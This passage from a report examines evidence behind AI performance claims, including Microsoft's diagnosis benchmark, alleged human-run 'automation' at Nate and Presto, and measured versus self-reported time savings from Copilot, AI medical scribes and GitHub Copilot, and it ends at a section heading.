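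The mix of cases is a separate problem. Medical students learn that hoofbeats usually mean horses (common illnesses), not zebras (rare ones), and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure a false positive rate, here the share of healthy people in whom the system would find a disease. As with the essay detectors, even a low rate could mean more false alarms than correct findings in a clinic where few patients are seriously ill, and the benchmark would not reveal this.

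The emergency cases partly address the objection. They are more typical, and the doctors did better on them, so the system's lead shrank to 33 points. But Park says the cases came from data on US emergency admissions. If so, they probably include few of the patients whom doctors examined and sent home.

### Tests with real patients

Both versions of the study used simulated patients, who describe their symptoms clearly and whose test results arrive immediately. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. A broader evidence review in a supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) concludes that leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks, but that most studies rely on simulated or written cases and do not establish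 safety or effectiveness in real care.

Microsoft accepted this limit from the start. King and Nori called MAI-DxO a research demonstration, said it was not approved for clinical use, and asked for evidence from real clinics. According to Park, Microsoft has also promised to share its evaluation code and cost-estimation method with researchers, which would let outsiders check more of the work.

Microsoft is starting a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the doctors, who can examine patients and call in specialists. The study should show how the system performs on an ordinary mix of patients. It will not show whether patients recover better with the system's help, because the doctors will still decide the treatment.

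## Nate and Presto: automation that people were doing

Nate, an online shopping app, and Presto Automation, which sells a voice system for drive-through restaurants, both told investors that their products completed more than 90 per cent of orders automatically. US authorities say overseas workers entered nearly all of Nate's orders at the time, and most or all of the orders that Presto's own software took. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Nate's founder has pleaded not guilty to fraud, so the claims about Nate remain allegations.

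### What an automation rate measures

An automation rate is the share of tasks that software completes with no human help:

tasks completed with no human help ÷ all tasks

A company can raise its automation rate by leaving contractors out of "human help" or failed orders out of "all tasks". The rate is also a poor measure of how much of the work the software does. If a person spends two seconds approving each order, the rate is zero, even though the software does nearly everything.

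Customers cannot see Nate's automation rate because their purchases arrive whether a person or a program placed the order. A long wait could mean that someone is typing or that the website is slow. Investors can make a test purchase, but it shows only that the order went through. The evidence that would settle the question, such as activity logs and records of payments to contractors, stays inside the company.

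Investors care about the automation rate because each order that a person handles adds to the company's wage costs. Suppose a contractor is paid $6 an hour and completes 20 orders an hour, so each order costs 30 cents in wages, and the company earns 10 cents an order before those wages. On a million orders, the company would make $85,000 after wages if software completed 95 per cent of them, and lose $200,000 if people completed them all.

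### Nate's alleged rate of zero

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and opened the app to the public in July 2020. Nate said users could buy from any shopping site with a single tap, and its AI would select the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the purchase.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, filed a parallel civil complaint. According to the complaint, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in a February 2020 email exchange for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the success rate was 93 to 97 per cent for a globally representative user base, and above 99 per cent for Nate's target audiences and sites. He had told another fund that an order took 10 seconds on average.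 The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand. Each fund invested $4 million within five weeks of the email exchange.

Saniger's figures left out failures caused by declined cards and sold-out goods, which is reasonable, because a person could not have completed those orders either. The defence might argue that the email's phrase "the automation piece only" meant the software's performance when it ran. But the employee had asked about human involvement "today", and the SEC alleges that Nate had no working AI model at the time.

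In 2021 Nate raised about $34 million more, using a presentation that described neural networks able to "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On 11 June, in the month that round closed, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC says Nate raised over $42 million in total. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

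*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment, which alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand while the automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors say Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it was never able to complete purchases consistently. By that account, the technology may have completed some purchases, but not at a rate near 93 per cent.

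Nate had an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a "trade secret". The SEC alleges that he also told engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other staff, so most employees did not know what state it was in.

Saniger also allegedly arranged for investors' tests to succeed. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the purchases, and they had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could process those investors' later orders promptly. An investor who tried the app from a personal account would have learned little about the service that ordinary users received. Nate would have found it harder to stage a test that used an unfamiliar account or placed several hundred orders at once.

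In autumn 2021 Nate began using bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. The SEC accepts that the bots completed a significant portion of orders without manual work, so Nate's automation rate rose above zero. But Saniger had sold investors on a more capable technology, and Nate had warned in an earlier presentation that bots crash whenever a shop adds a new product.

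The news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger allegedly maintained even after the article that people only checked payment risks, helped train the AI and completed purchases in certain "edge cases". Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. As of June 2026, he was free on a $250,000 bond, and the court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The civil case had moved more slowly because the SEC had to serve him with the complaint in Spain. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, calls this the first case over AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of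 a settlement.

### Presto's restaurant staff and remote workers

Presto, a Californian company, made most of its money from tablets that diners use to pay at the table. Its newer product, Presto Voice, takes spoken orders at drive-throughs. Presto went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, and it promoted Presto Voice heavily to investors. In a January order, the SEC (2025) found that Presto had misled investors about the product, which existed in three versions.

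| Version of Presto Voice | In use from | Speech recognition by | Orders that remote workers entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units at Presto's largest customer | November 2021 or earlier | Hi Auto, a supplier | Not given |
| Presto's original software | September 2022 | Presto | 100% |
| More advanced software, on trial at a few restaurants | June 2023 | Presto | About 70% |

Presto's original software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the software read a confirmation aloud. The customer heard a machine, but the system could not process any order without the worker. Presto nevertheless stated in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking.

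Presto also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 per cent at its largest customer's restaurants, and in January 2023 it claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95 per cent. Both measures counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If a restaurant took 1,000 orders with Presto's original software, and remote workers entered all of them while restaurant staff stepped in on 50, the non-intervention rate would be 95 per cent even though no orders were automated.

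The non-intervention rate is useful to a restaurant because its employees save time whether the software or a remote worker enters the order. Investors need the automation rate because Presto had to hire and supervise the remote workers. A financial analyst who covered Presto's shares had assumed that its figures counted help from anyone, including remote workers, as an intervention.

Even counting only interventions by restaurant staff, the 95 per cent figure was too high for much of the business by the end of 2023. Presto disclosed that December that its own software averaged 85 per cent, and that only certain restaurants reached 95. Staff were therefore stepping in on an average of 15 orders in 100, three times as many as a 95 per cent rate implies. The January figure may have been accurate at the time, since Presto had been installing its own software for only about four months.

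Some of Presto's units ran on Hi Auto's technology, which Presto called its own. Presto took the performance figures for these units from Hi Auto without checking them independently. Its executives knew that people supported the system "to some extent" but did not know how much. The SEC found that Presto had misled investors about whose technology had achieved the figures, and had no adequate basis for saying that these units eliminated human order taking. It did not find that the figures themselves were wrong.

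Several executives had seen the risk. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95 per cent while the AI was "doing NONE of the work". That was an exaggeration, because the software transcribed the speech, but people were entering every order that came through Presto's own system.

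Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and it took several attempts. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders. In November it added that over 70 per cent of orders needed their help, which suggested that the software handled nearly 30 per cent alone. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants trying the advanced version. At most other restaurants using Presto's own software, people were still involved in every order.

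The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again and imposed no fine. It credited the company's cooperation and its efforts to correct the problem in its summary of the case, and also noted its financial condition in the order. Investors had put $55.5 million into a share sale linked to the merger, and another $9.5 million in May 2023. By the time of the order, the shares were no longer listed on Nasdaq and investors led by Remus Capital had bought the company's assets. Presto (2025) announced that the business would continue privately as Presto Phoenix.

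### Fraud on investors and misleading advertising

A false automation rate can harm investors more than customers. A Nate user who received the right shoes got most of what the app had promised, although some users might have minded strangers handling their addresses and payment details. Investors thought they were buying a share of software that could serve more shoppers without more staff, but if the allegations are true, the company relied mostly on call-centre workers.

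The legal tests differ too. A company can break US advertising law without meaning to deceive anyone. Securities law covers statements that would matter to a reasonable investor, and the charge depends partly on what the speaker knew. The SEC's case against Presto relied on a provision that requires only negligence. Its complaint against Saniger alleges knowing or reckless deception, and the criminal charges require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The message about a rate of "essentially zero" is therefore important evidence of both the rate and what Saniger knew.

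Regulators can pursue such cases without a special law for AI. Quinn Emanuel compares Nate with Theranos, a blood-testing company that, according to the SEC, ran most samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyser. The firm also describes Kubient, whose AI software supposedly prevented about 300 per cent more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

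### Active Listening, a service without voice data

Nate and Presto completed orders, but Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" service allegedly lacked its main advertised capability. From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that AI could identify likely buyers from conversations near phones and other smart devices. The FTC alleges that the service used no voice data and that the companies instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup.

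The sales claims included precise numbers. Cox cited "570 different data sources", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. When Cox's customers were sceptical, MindSift drafted answers for Cox to send them, including a claim that voice made up "40%-50%" of the behaviour data the service used. It also told customers that Facebook or Google would provide "additional validation" by matching the people on the list. Such a match can confirm that an email address belongs to an account, but not that anyone overheard its owner's conversations.

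Customers could more easily check the promise of local advertising. A business could ask for people within, say, ten miles, but the FTC alleges that the lists covered the whole country and that only a fraction of the people on them lived nearby. A customer who got replies from distant states might have noticed this.

Under the FTC's final orders of August 2026, Cox must pay $880,000 of the $930,000 total and the other two firms $25,000 each (PPC Land, 2026). The agency can use the money to compensate Cox's customers. None of the three admitted or denied the allegations. The orders last 20 years and require the companies to keep the evidence behind their advertising claims and any evidence that contradicts them. The FTC also alleged that the companies had no valid consent to use people's voice data, so the service would have broken the law even if it had worked.

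### Human help that a vendor discloses

Many AI products openly rely on people, and customers may prefer them for it. Pieces Technologies, for example, publicly described how physicians review hospital summaries that its software flags. Presto's filings from late 2023 were much more useful than its earlier ones because the company disclosed what the remote workers did and how often each version of its own software needed them. An investor could use those figures to estimate how quickly labour costs would grow with sales.

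Founders often defend human help as a stage in building a product. It lets a company find out whether customers want a service before spending years automating it, and the workers' completed orders can be used to train the software. Presto's experience partly supports this defence. Remote workers entered every order in the original version of its product, but only about 70 per cent in the version it began testing nine months later. The workers also kept orders accurate. A Presto executive had written in January 2022 that accuracy could reach 95 per cent or more "with humans".

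This is a good reason to employ the workers, but it doesn't justify presenting their work as the software's. Software may also fail to improve enough, as prosecutors say happened at Nate. People who invest at this stage are betting on future automation, and the current automation rate is some of the best evidence they can have. They need a rate that counts an order as automated only if nobody, including contractors, helped with it, and they need the same rate for earlier months. They also need the average time people spend on each order, because approving an order in two seconds lowers the rate as much as typing in the entire order.

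## Microsoft Copilot: time saved according to surveys, trials and software logs

In November 2023, Microsoft launched 365 Copilot for business customers, an assistant that drafts text, summarises meetings and searches a company's files inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft advertised it with figures for the time and money it would save, and the National Advertising Division reviewed its claims in 2025 as part of its routine monitoring. Most published figures for Copilot are users' own estimates of the time they save. Researchers have measured the time directly in only a few settings, most thoroughly for a related product that drafts doctors' notes. They found much smaller savings than Microsoft's surveys had suggested.

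### A survey of 885 users

Microsoft's website claimed that after 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks with Copilot, "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive". According to the National Advertising Division's *Case #7390* (2025), the figures came from a survey of 885 business users who had used Copilot for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks, or longer. They answered questions about its benefits on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

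Microsoft compared people with different amounts of experience, although the advertisement's opening words, "over the course of", suggest that it followed the same people as they improved with practice. Users who found Copilot useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week, which would raise the percentage in the last group even if nobody became more productive. Chance could also account for part of the 8-point rise from 67 to 75 per cent, which has a margin of error of about 7 points if the three groups were of equal size.

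The reviewers objected mainly to the kind of evidence. Microsoft had asked people about their impressions, but the reviewers judged the claim to be an objective one about productivity, despite the word "say", because it included exact percentages and periods. They added that people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may bias their answers. Microsoft replied that users must perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it.

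The ruling is debatable, because Microsoft had evidence that these percentages of respondents said they were more productive. But many readers would take the figures as a measurement of work done. The remedy was also mild, since the reviewers only recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

Microsoft had also advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data" without mentioning the limits, which were 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting. It gave the reviewers diagnostic records from a typical working week, which showed that very few requests failed or came back cut short because a file was too big. The reviewers accepted this evidence and concluded that the limits did not affect how customers used the product. Microsoft had no such records of use to support its productivity claim, only users' opinions.

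Microsoft said it disagreed with the conclusions "about the phrasing of our advertising" and about whether the advertising implied certain claims, but would follow the recommendations.

### The claims that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft told the reviewers that it had removed five other claims in the ordinary course of business and would not use them again:

- everyday tasks completed 29 per cent faster
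- first drafts written 43 per cent faster
- 420 hours saved daily
- 71 per cent of users saying that Copilot saves them time on mundane tasks
- a projected return of 112 to 457 per cent over three years

The National Advertising Division therefore did not rule on the claims. It treats them as if it had recommended withdrawing them, but nobody has found them false.

The claim of 420 hours saved is hard to interpret without the number of users. Divided among 1,000 staff, it would be a substantial saving of about 25 minutes each, but among 10,000 it would be only about 2.5 minutes each.

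"43 per cent faster" has two common meanings. If it means 43 per cent less time, a draft that used to take an hour now takes 34 minutes. If it means people write at 1.43 times their old speed, the same draft takes 42 minutes.

A projected return of 112 per cent means that every dollar spent brings benefits worth $2.12, and a return of 457 per cent means $5.57. These projections depend on further assumptions, including the value of an hour saved, which is usually set at the employee's wage. That value is right only if the employee uses the hour for something worth at least as much to the company.

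### Two British trials from the same months

The British government tested Copilot on 20,000 employees in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Near the end, 7,115 of them answered a survey that asked how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17 per cent of users noticed no clear saving.

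Counting the top band as 60 minutes understated the savings people reported, because everyone in that band had reported more. But the people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than those who did not, which probably raised the average. Only 2 per cent of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas about 20 per cent of all licence holders did not use it in a given 30 days. If non-respondents saved nothing, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes a day, and if they saved half as much as respondents, it would be about 18.

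The trial had no comparison group. The Government Digital Service advised readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research, but the minister's announcement (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025) simply called the methodology "robust".

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. It gave about 30 per cent of the licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to volunteers. It then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analyses 300 diaries, 82 per cent of them from volunteers.

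The department then corrected for two problems that a general question about time saved would miss. Some people never used what Copilot produced, and others did tasks only because they had Copilot. In both cases the department counted the time as lost. This reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours for images into a loss of 0.5. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, which left it the largest of any task. The correction may understate the benefit of new tasks, since a chart that someone would not otherwise have made can still be useful.

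Because people may misjudge how long a task would have taken, the department also timed 11 staff, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst graded the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
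| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The slide would count as a 42 per cent saving if only time were measured, but the people who made it with Copilot got much more wrong. In data analysis, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, which contradicts the savings reported in the diaries. With only two or three people in each group, one skilled or slow participant could have produced any of these differences. The department treats the timings only as a supplement to the diaries.

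The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement. But it described this question as "not a key aim of the evaluation" and reported collecting little data on it, so the result is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

The department warns against comparing its findings with those of other departments, which used different methods. Still, the two sets of self-reports differ less than the trials' conclusions suggest. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of recorded uses gives a little over 600 hours for 300 people in a week, or about 24 minutes each per working day. Without the corrections for unused output and extra tasks, it would have been roughly 55 minutes. The cross-government figure of 26 minutes is therefore plausible as a summary of how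 much time users believe they save, but neither trial shows how much more work they finished.

### A later evaluation with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 2,535 staff who did not have Copilot as well as 1,716 who did, and estimated that it saved users 19 minutes a day. Comparing the two groups was better than asking only users, but the estimate still relied on self-reports, and managers and colleagues had helped decide who got a licence.

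The 19 minutes is the average saving per task across eight tasks, and is easy to mistake for a daily total. The estimates range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and add up to 155 minutes. A saving of more than two and a half hours a day is hard to believe, since only 30 per cent of users said they saved more than one hour. Some of the estimates are therefore probably too high.

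The size of the estimate also depends on whether the analysts adjust for interest in AI. The difference was 10 to 12 minutes per task when they allowed for factors such as grade, age and type of job, and 19 minutes when they also allowed for interest in AI. They explain that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks when they don't have Copilot. But they asked about interest in AI only after the users had spent months with Copilot, which may have changed the users' answers. The analysts had chosen this adjustment before they collected the data, so they did not pick it for its result.

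### How 26 minutes becomes two weeks

To turn a daily saving into a yearly one, multiply it by the number of working days and divide by the length of a working day:

26 minutes × 222 days ÷ 444 minutes = 13 days

The Government Digital Service did not explain how it calculated the 13 days, but a year of 222 working days, each 7 hours 24 minutes long, gives exactly that figure. Microsoft then described the result as "nearly two weeks of time saved per year per person". It seems to have read the 13 days as calendar days. Thirteen working days are more than two and a half working weeks, so Microsoft's description understated the published figure.

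The assumptions behind the 13 days are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The calculation extends a three-month trial to a full year and applies the 26-minute saving to every working day. Some respondents may have reported the time they saved on a typical day when they used Copilot. Someone who saves 26 minutes on three days out of five gains fewer than 8 days a year.

The yearly figure also makes scattered minutes look like a single block of time off. An employer could do without someone for 13 consecutive days, but may gain nothing from five minutes saved after a meeting and three on an email. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 89 per cent of those who reported what they did with the time said they spent it on other work. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned strategic tasks, training sessions and a lunchtime walk, which may benefit the employee but should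 not be counted as extra output.

If 20,000 employees each saved 13 days a year, the total would be 260,000 working days, or the work of about 1,170 full-time staff. That estimate would come from a single survey question with a few answer options.

### Randomised trials of software that writes doctors' notes

The time doctors spend writing notes is easier to study than time spent on general office work, because hospital record systems log it for each doctor. Microsoft's DAX Copilot is an AI scribe. According to *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, the doctor gets the patient's consent and starts a recording. The software usually has a draft note ready less than a minute after the visit ends, and the doctor then reviews and corrects it.

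Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared DAX and a competitor, Nabla, in a randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to DAX, Nabla or their usual way of working for two months from November 2024, so enthusiasm for AI should not differ much between the groups. The main measure was the change in logged writing time per note.

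| | Nabla | DAX Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which doctors used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in writing time, compared with usual care | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |
| Change in well-being score (scale of 10 to 50), compared with usual care | +2.69 | +2.83 |

Nabla's saving is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 17 per cent. The result for DAX is consistent with a modest saving, no effect or a slight slowdown. The gap between the two is 7.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about the same size, so it is not clear that Nabla saves more time.

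UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla, a drop of 41 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe. A company that reported only the times before and after could have advertised a 15 per cent cut, although the time fell nearly half as much without the software. The 23-second difference between the groups would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day about 8 minutes.

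Two other studies found somewhat larger savings per day. In a trial at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to receive an AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours per day on documentation, which is about the same. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital paid for the software and that its maker did not fund the trial.

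The largest comparison covers more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without at the same institutions, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. It was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. RheumNow reports that clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes per day on documentation, a 10 per cent reduction, very close to Nabla's result at UCLA. But their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks there. They saw an average of half a patient more per week.

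### What the vendors had claimed

Microsoft claimed much larger time savings for DAX. *Your clinical documentation copilot*, an older page from its subsidiary Nuance, advertised savings of 7 minutes per patient visit and a 50 per cent cut in documentation time. Microsoft's *DAX Copilot* later gave an average saving of 5 minutes per visit, based on the company's own survey of 879 clinicians in July 2024.

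At UCLA, doctors in the Nabla group spent an average of four and a half minutes writing a note before they had a scribe, so a scribe could not save them 5 minutes of writing on a typical visit. The comparison is not entirely fair to Microsoft, because the surveyed clinicians may write longer notes or may have counted time that the UCLA researchers did not, such as looking up earlier results. The UCLA doctors also used DAX in only a third of their visits, which reduces its average effect.

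We can allow generously for that dilution by assuming that DAX cut writing time by 9.4 per cent, the most favourable end of its confidence interval, and that the whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it. If these doctors' notes took about as long as those in the other groups, each use would have saved about 75 seconds, a quarter of the 5 minutes in Microsoft's survey.

Microsoft still publishes survey results. It says that clinicians at Cooper University Health Care in New Jersey save 4.15 minutes per patient with Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX, and that Cooper estimates this adds up to more than an hour a day. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI* adds that the survey covered 30 users. That is far too few to justify reporting the time saved to two decimal places.

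Doctors who have no product to sell also report large time savings. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* notes that some report saving more than an hour a day, and suggests that a good experience with a scribe may make the savings seem greater. Researchers have found a similar gap between programmers' perceived and measured speed. Some doctors may save an hour, because an average can hide large differences between people, but if many did, the average in the logs should have been higher.

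Vendors can also use independent results in their marketing. Nabla's *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025) promoted the UCLA trial a week after it came out. The headline is accurate, since the trial found a gain, but a hospital would still need the figure of 23 seconds per note to decide whether the gain is worth the price.

### Time spent checking

Copilot can summarise a long report in seconds, but finding out whether the summary is right may mean reading the report. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that AI speeds up the production of research material more than its evaluation, and that people must spend time checking even when the material turns out to be sound. The time needed depends on how new the subject is, how much the reader knows and what would happen if a mistake got through. The paper discusses research in general and does not measure how long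 checking takes.

The British evaluations provide some evidence on checking time. In the diaries that the Department for Business and Trade collected, people said that 51 per cent of emails took less time to check with Copilot, while 30 per cent of presentations and 29 per cent of computer code took longer. A few users at the Department for Work and Pensions said that checking cancelled out the time saved. One had to go back over the results to see whether they were relevant, and felt that doing the job by hand "would have been better".

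When a survey asks only how much time Copilot saved, respondents must decide whether to subtract the time they spent checking its output. Suppose someone would need 40 minutes to summarise a report, and Copilot does it in 1 minute. If the person then spends 20 minutes comparing the summary with the original, the saving is 19 minutes, but a respondent who remembers only the drafting might report 39. The UCLA logs avoid part of this problem because they include the time doctors spend correcting a draft within the note. They don't measure the consequences of errors that nobody corrects. The doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

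Scientists report much larger savings than British civil servants. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 84 minutes per working day. The models had improved greatly since the British trials, and scientists may have more work that suits AI. But Google and Google DeepMind belong to a company that sells AI, and the hours are again users' own estimates.

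The saved time may not all become finished research. About 41 per cent of the same scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to come up with ideas, and the delay had moved to testing them.

### The case for asking users

Microsoft's reply to the advertising reviewers has some merit, because an employer gains nothing from a licence that nobody uses. At the Department for Business and Trade, only about 30 per cent of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. Employers can use a survey to find out why the others did not, and whether better training would help. The department found that people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it, but most amounts of formal training made no clear difference.

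Surveys can also cover work that leaves no useful log. A medical record system shows how long a doctor had a note open, but software doesn't record how long a civil servant spent thinking about a policy.

Users also report benefits that measurements of time saved don't capture. A civil servant with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that meetings had required total concentration, and that Copilot's notes let them check what had been said. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions described less mental effort. They also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than colleagues without Copilot, after the adjustments.

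At UCLA, doctors with DAX saved no measurable time, yet their well-being scores improved slightly more than those of doctors with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, senior author on the large comparison, said the modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole fall in burnout that earlier studies had linked to scribes. Doctors may find correcting a draft less tiring than writing one, or may like being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

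Part of the improvement may come from doctors expecting the scribe to help, because every doctor knew whether they had one. The UCLA researchers want larger trials to confirm the improvement. If it is real, a hospital that is losing exhausted doctors could reasonably buy DAX even though the software saves them no time. Microsoft would then have good grounds to advertise lower burnout, but still not to claim that DAX saves 5 minutes per visit.

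## Coding assistants: faster by the clock or only by impression

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells a programming assistant called Copilot, a different product from the office assistant of the same name, that suggests code as programmers type. Its best-known performance figure is that programmers work 55 per cent faster with it. The figure comes from a timed experiment, which is better evidence than an opinion survey, but all the participants wrote the same small program. Later trials found smaller gains, and in one from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI while believing that it saved them time. The tools in that trial are long out of date. Programmers probably do work faster with today's tools, but nobody has a good measurement of how much, partly because many programmers now refuse to work without AI.

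### The experiment behind "55 per cent faster"

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from May and June 2022. The four researchers, two of whom worked at GitHub and one at Microsoft, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork and randomly chose 45 to use Copilot.

Every programmer had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The instructions called it a "toy" server because it did not have to handle network traffic, only read a request as text and return the right response as text. Timing ended when the program passed 12 automated tests, which the programmers could see in advance. Pay ranged from $20 for those who took more than 150 minutes to $160 for those who finished within 30.

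Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 per cent, so the experiment is fairly convincing evidence that Copilot helped with this task but gives only a rough estimate of how much. The four slowest programmers, who each needed more than 300 minutes, were all in the group without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

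Some features of the experiment probably made Copilot look slightly worse than it was. Five people in the Copilot group had not finished signing up and started without it. The averages also leave out everyone who gave up, and more people gave up in the group without Copilot.

The phrase "55.8 per cent faster" is ambiguous in the same way as Microsoft's "43 per cent faster", and it can also make the result look smaller than it is. Here it means 55.8 per cent less time, or 2.26 times the speed. Peng and colleagues also call it a "55.8% increase in productivity", which would be only 1.56 times the speed.

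The choice of task matters far more. Programmers have posted the code for many small web servers online, so Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs. Most paid programming consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. Peng and colleagues point out that the benefit may differ for such work, and that they did not examine code quality.

### How the figure spread

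The figure has been repeated without these cautions. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper on the economic effects of Copilot, calls the 55.8 per cent "an important finding" and uses the experiment to support the much broader claim that generative AI is having "a dramatic impact on software development". The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) found that the 55 per cent figure had become the most repeated productivity number in the literature it examined. An employer who reads the figure on a slide cannot tell that it comes from an exercise of about two hours.

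According to *Vibe Coding*, the consultancy McKinsey found similar savings in a laboratory study of more than 40 of its own developers. But every study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub's. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, at three organisations, found an effect roughly half the size of GitHub's, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers, found that those with AI were about 21 per cent faster.

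A gain of a fifth would still be worth far more than most software licences cost. GitHub's number comes from a real measurement, but people apply it to work the measurement did not cover, much as Workado applied a result for research abstracts to all writing.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

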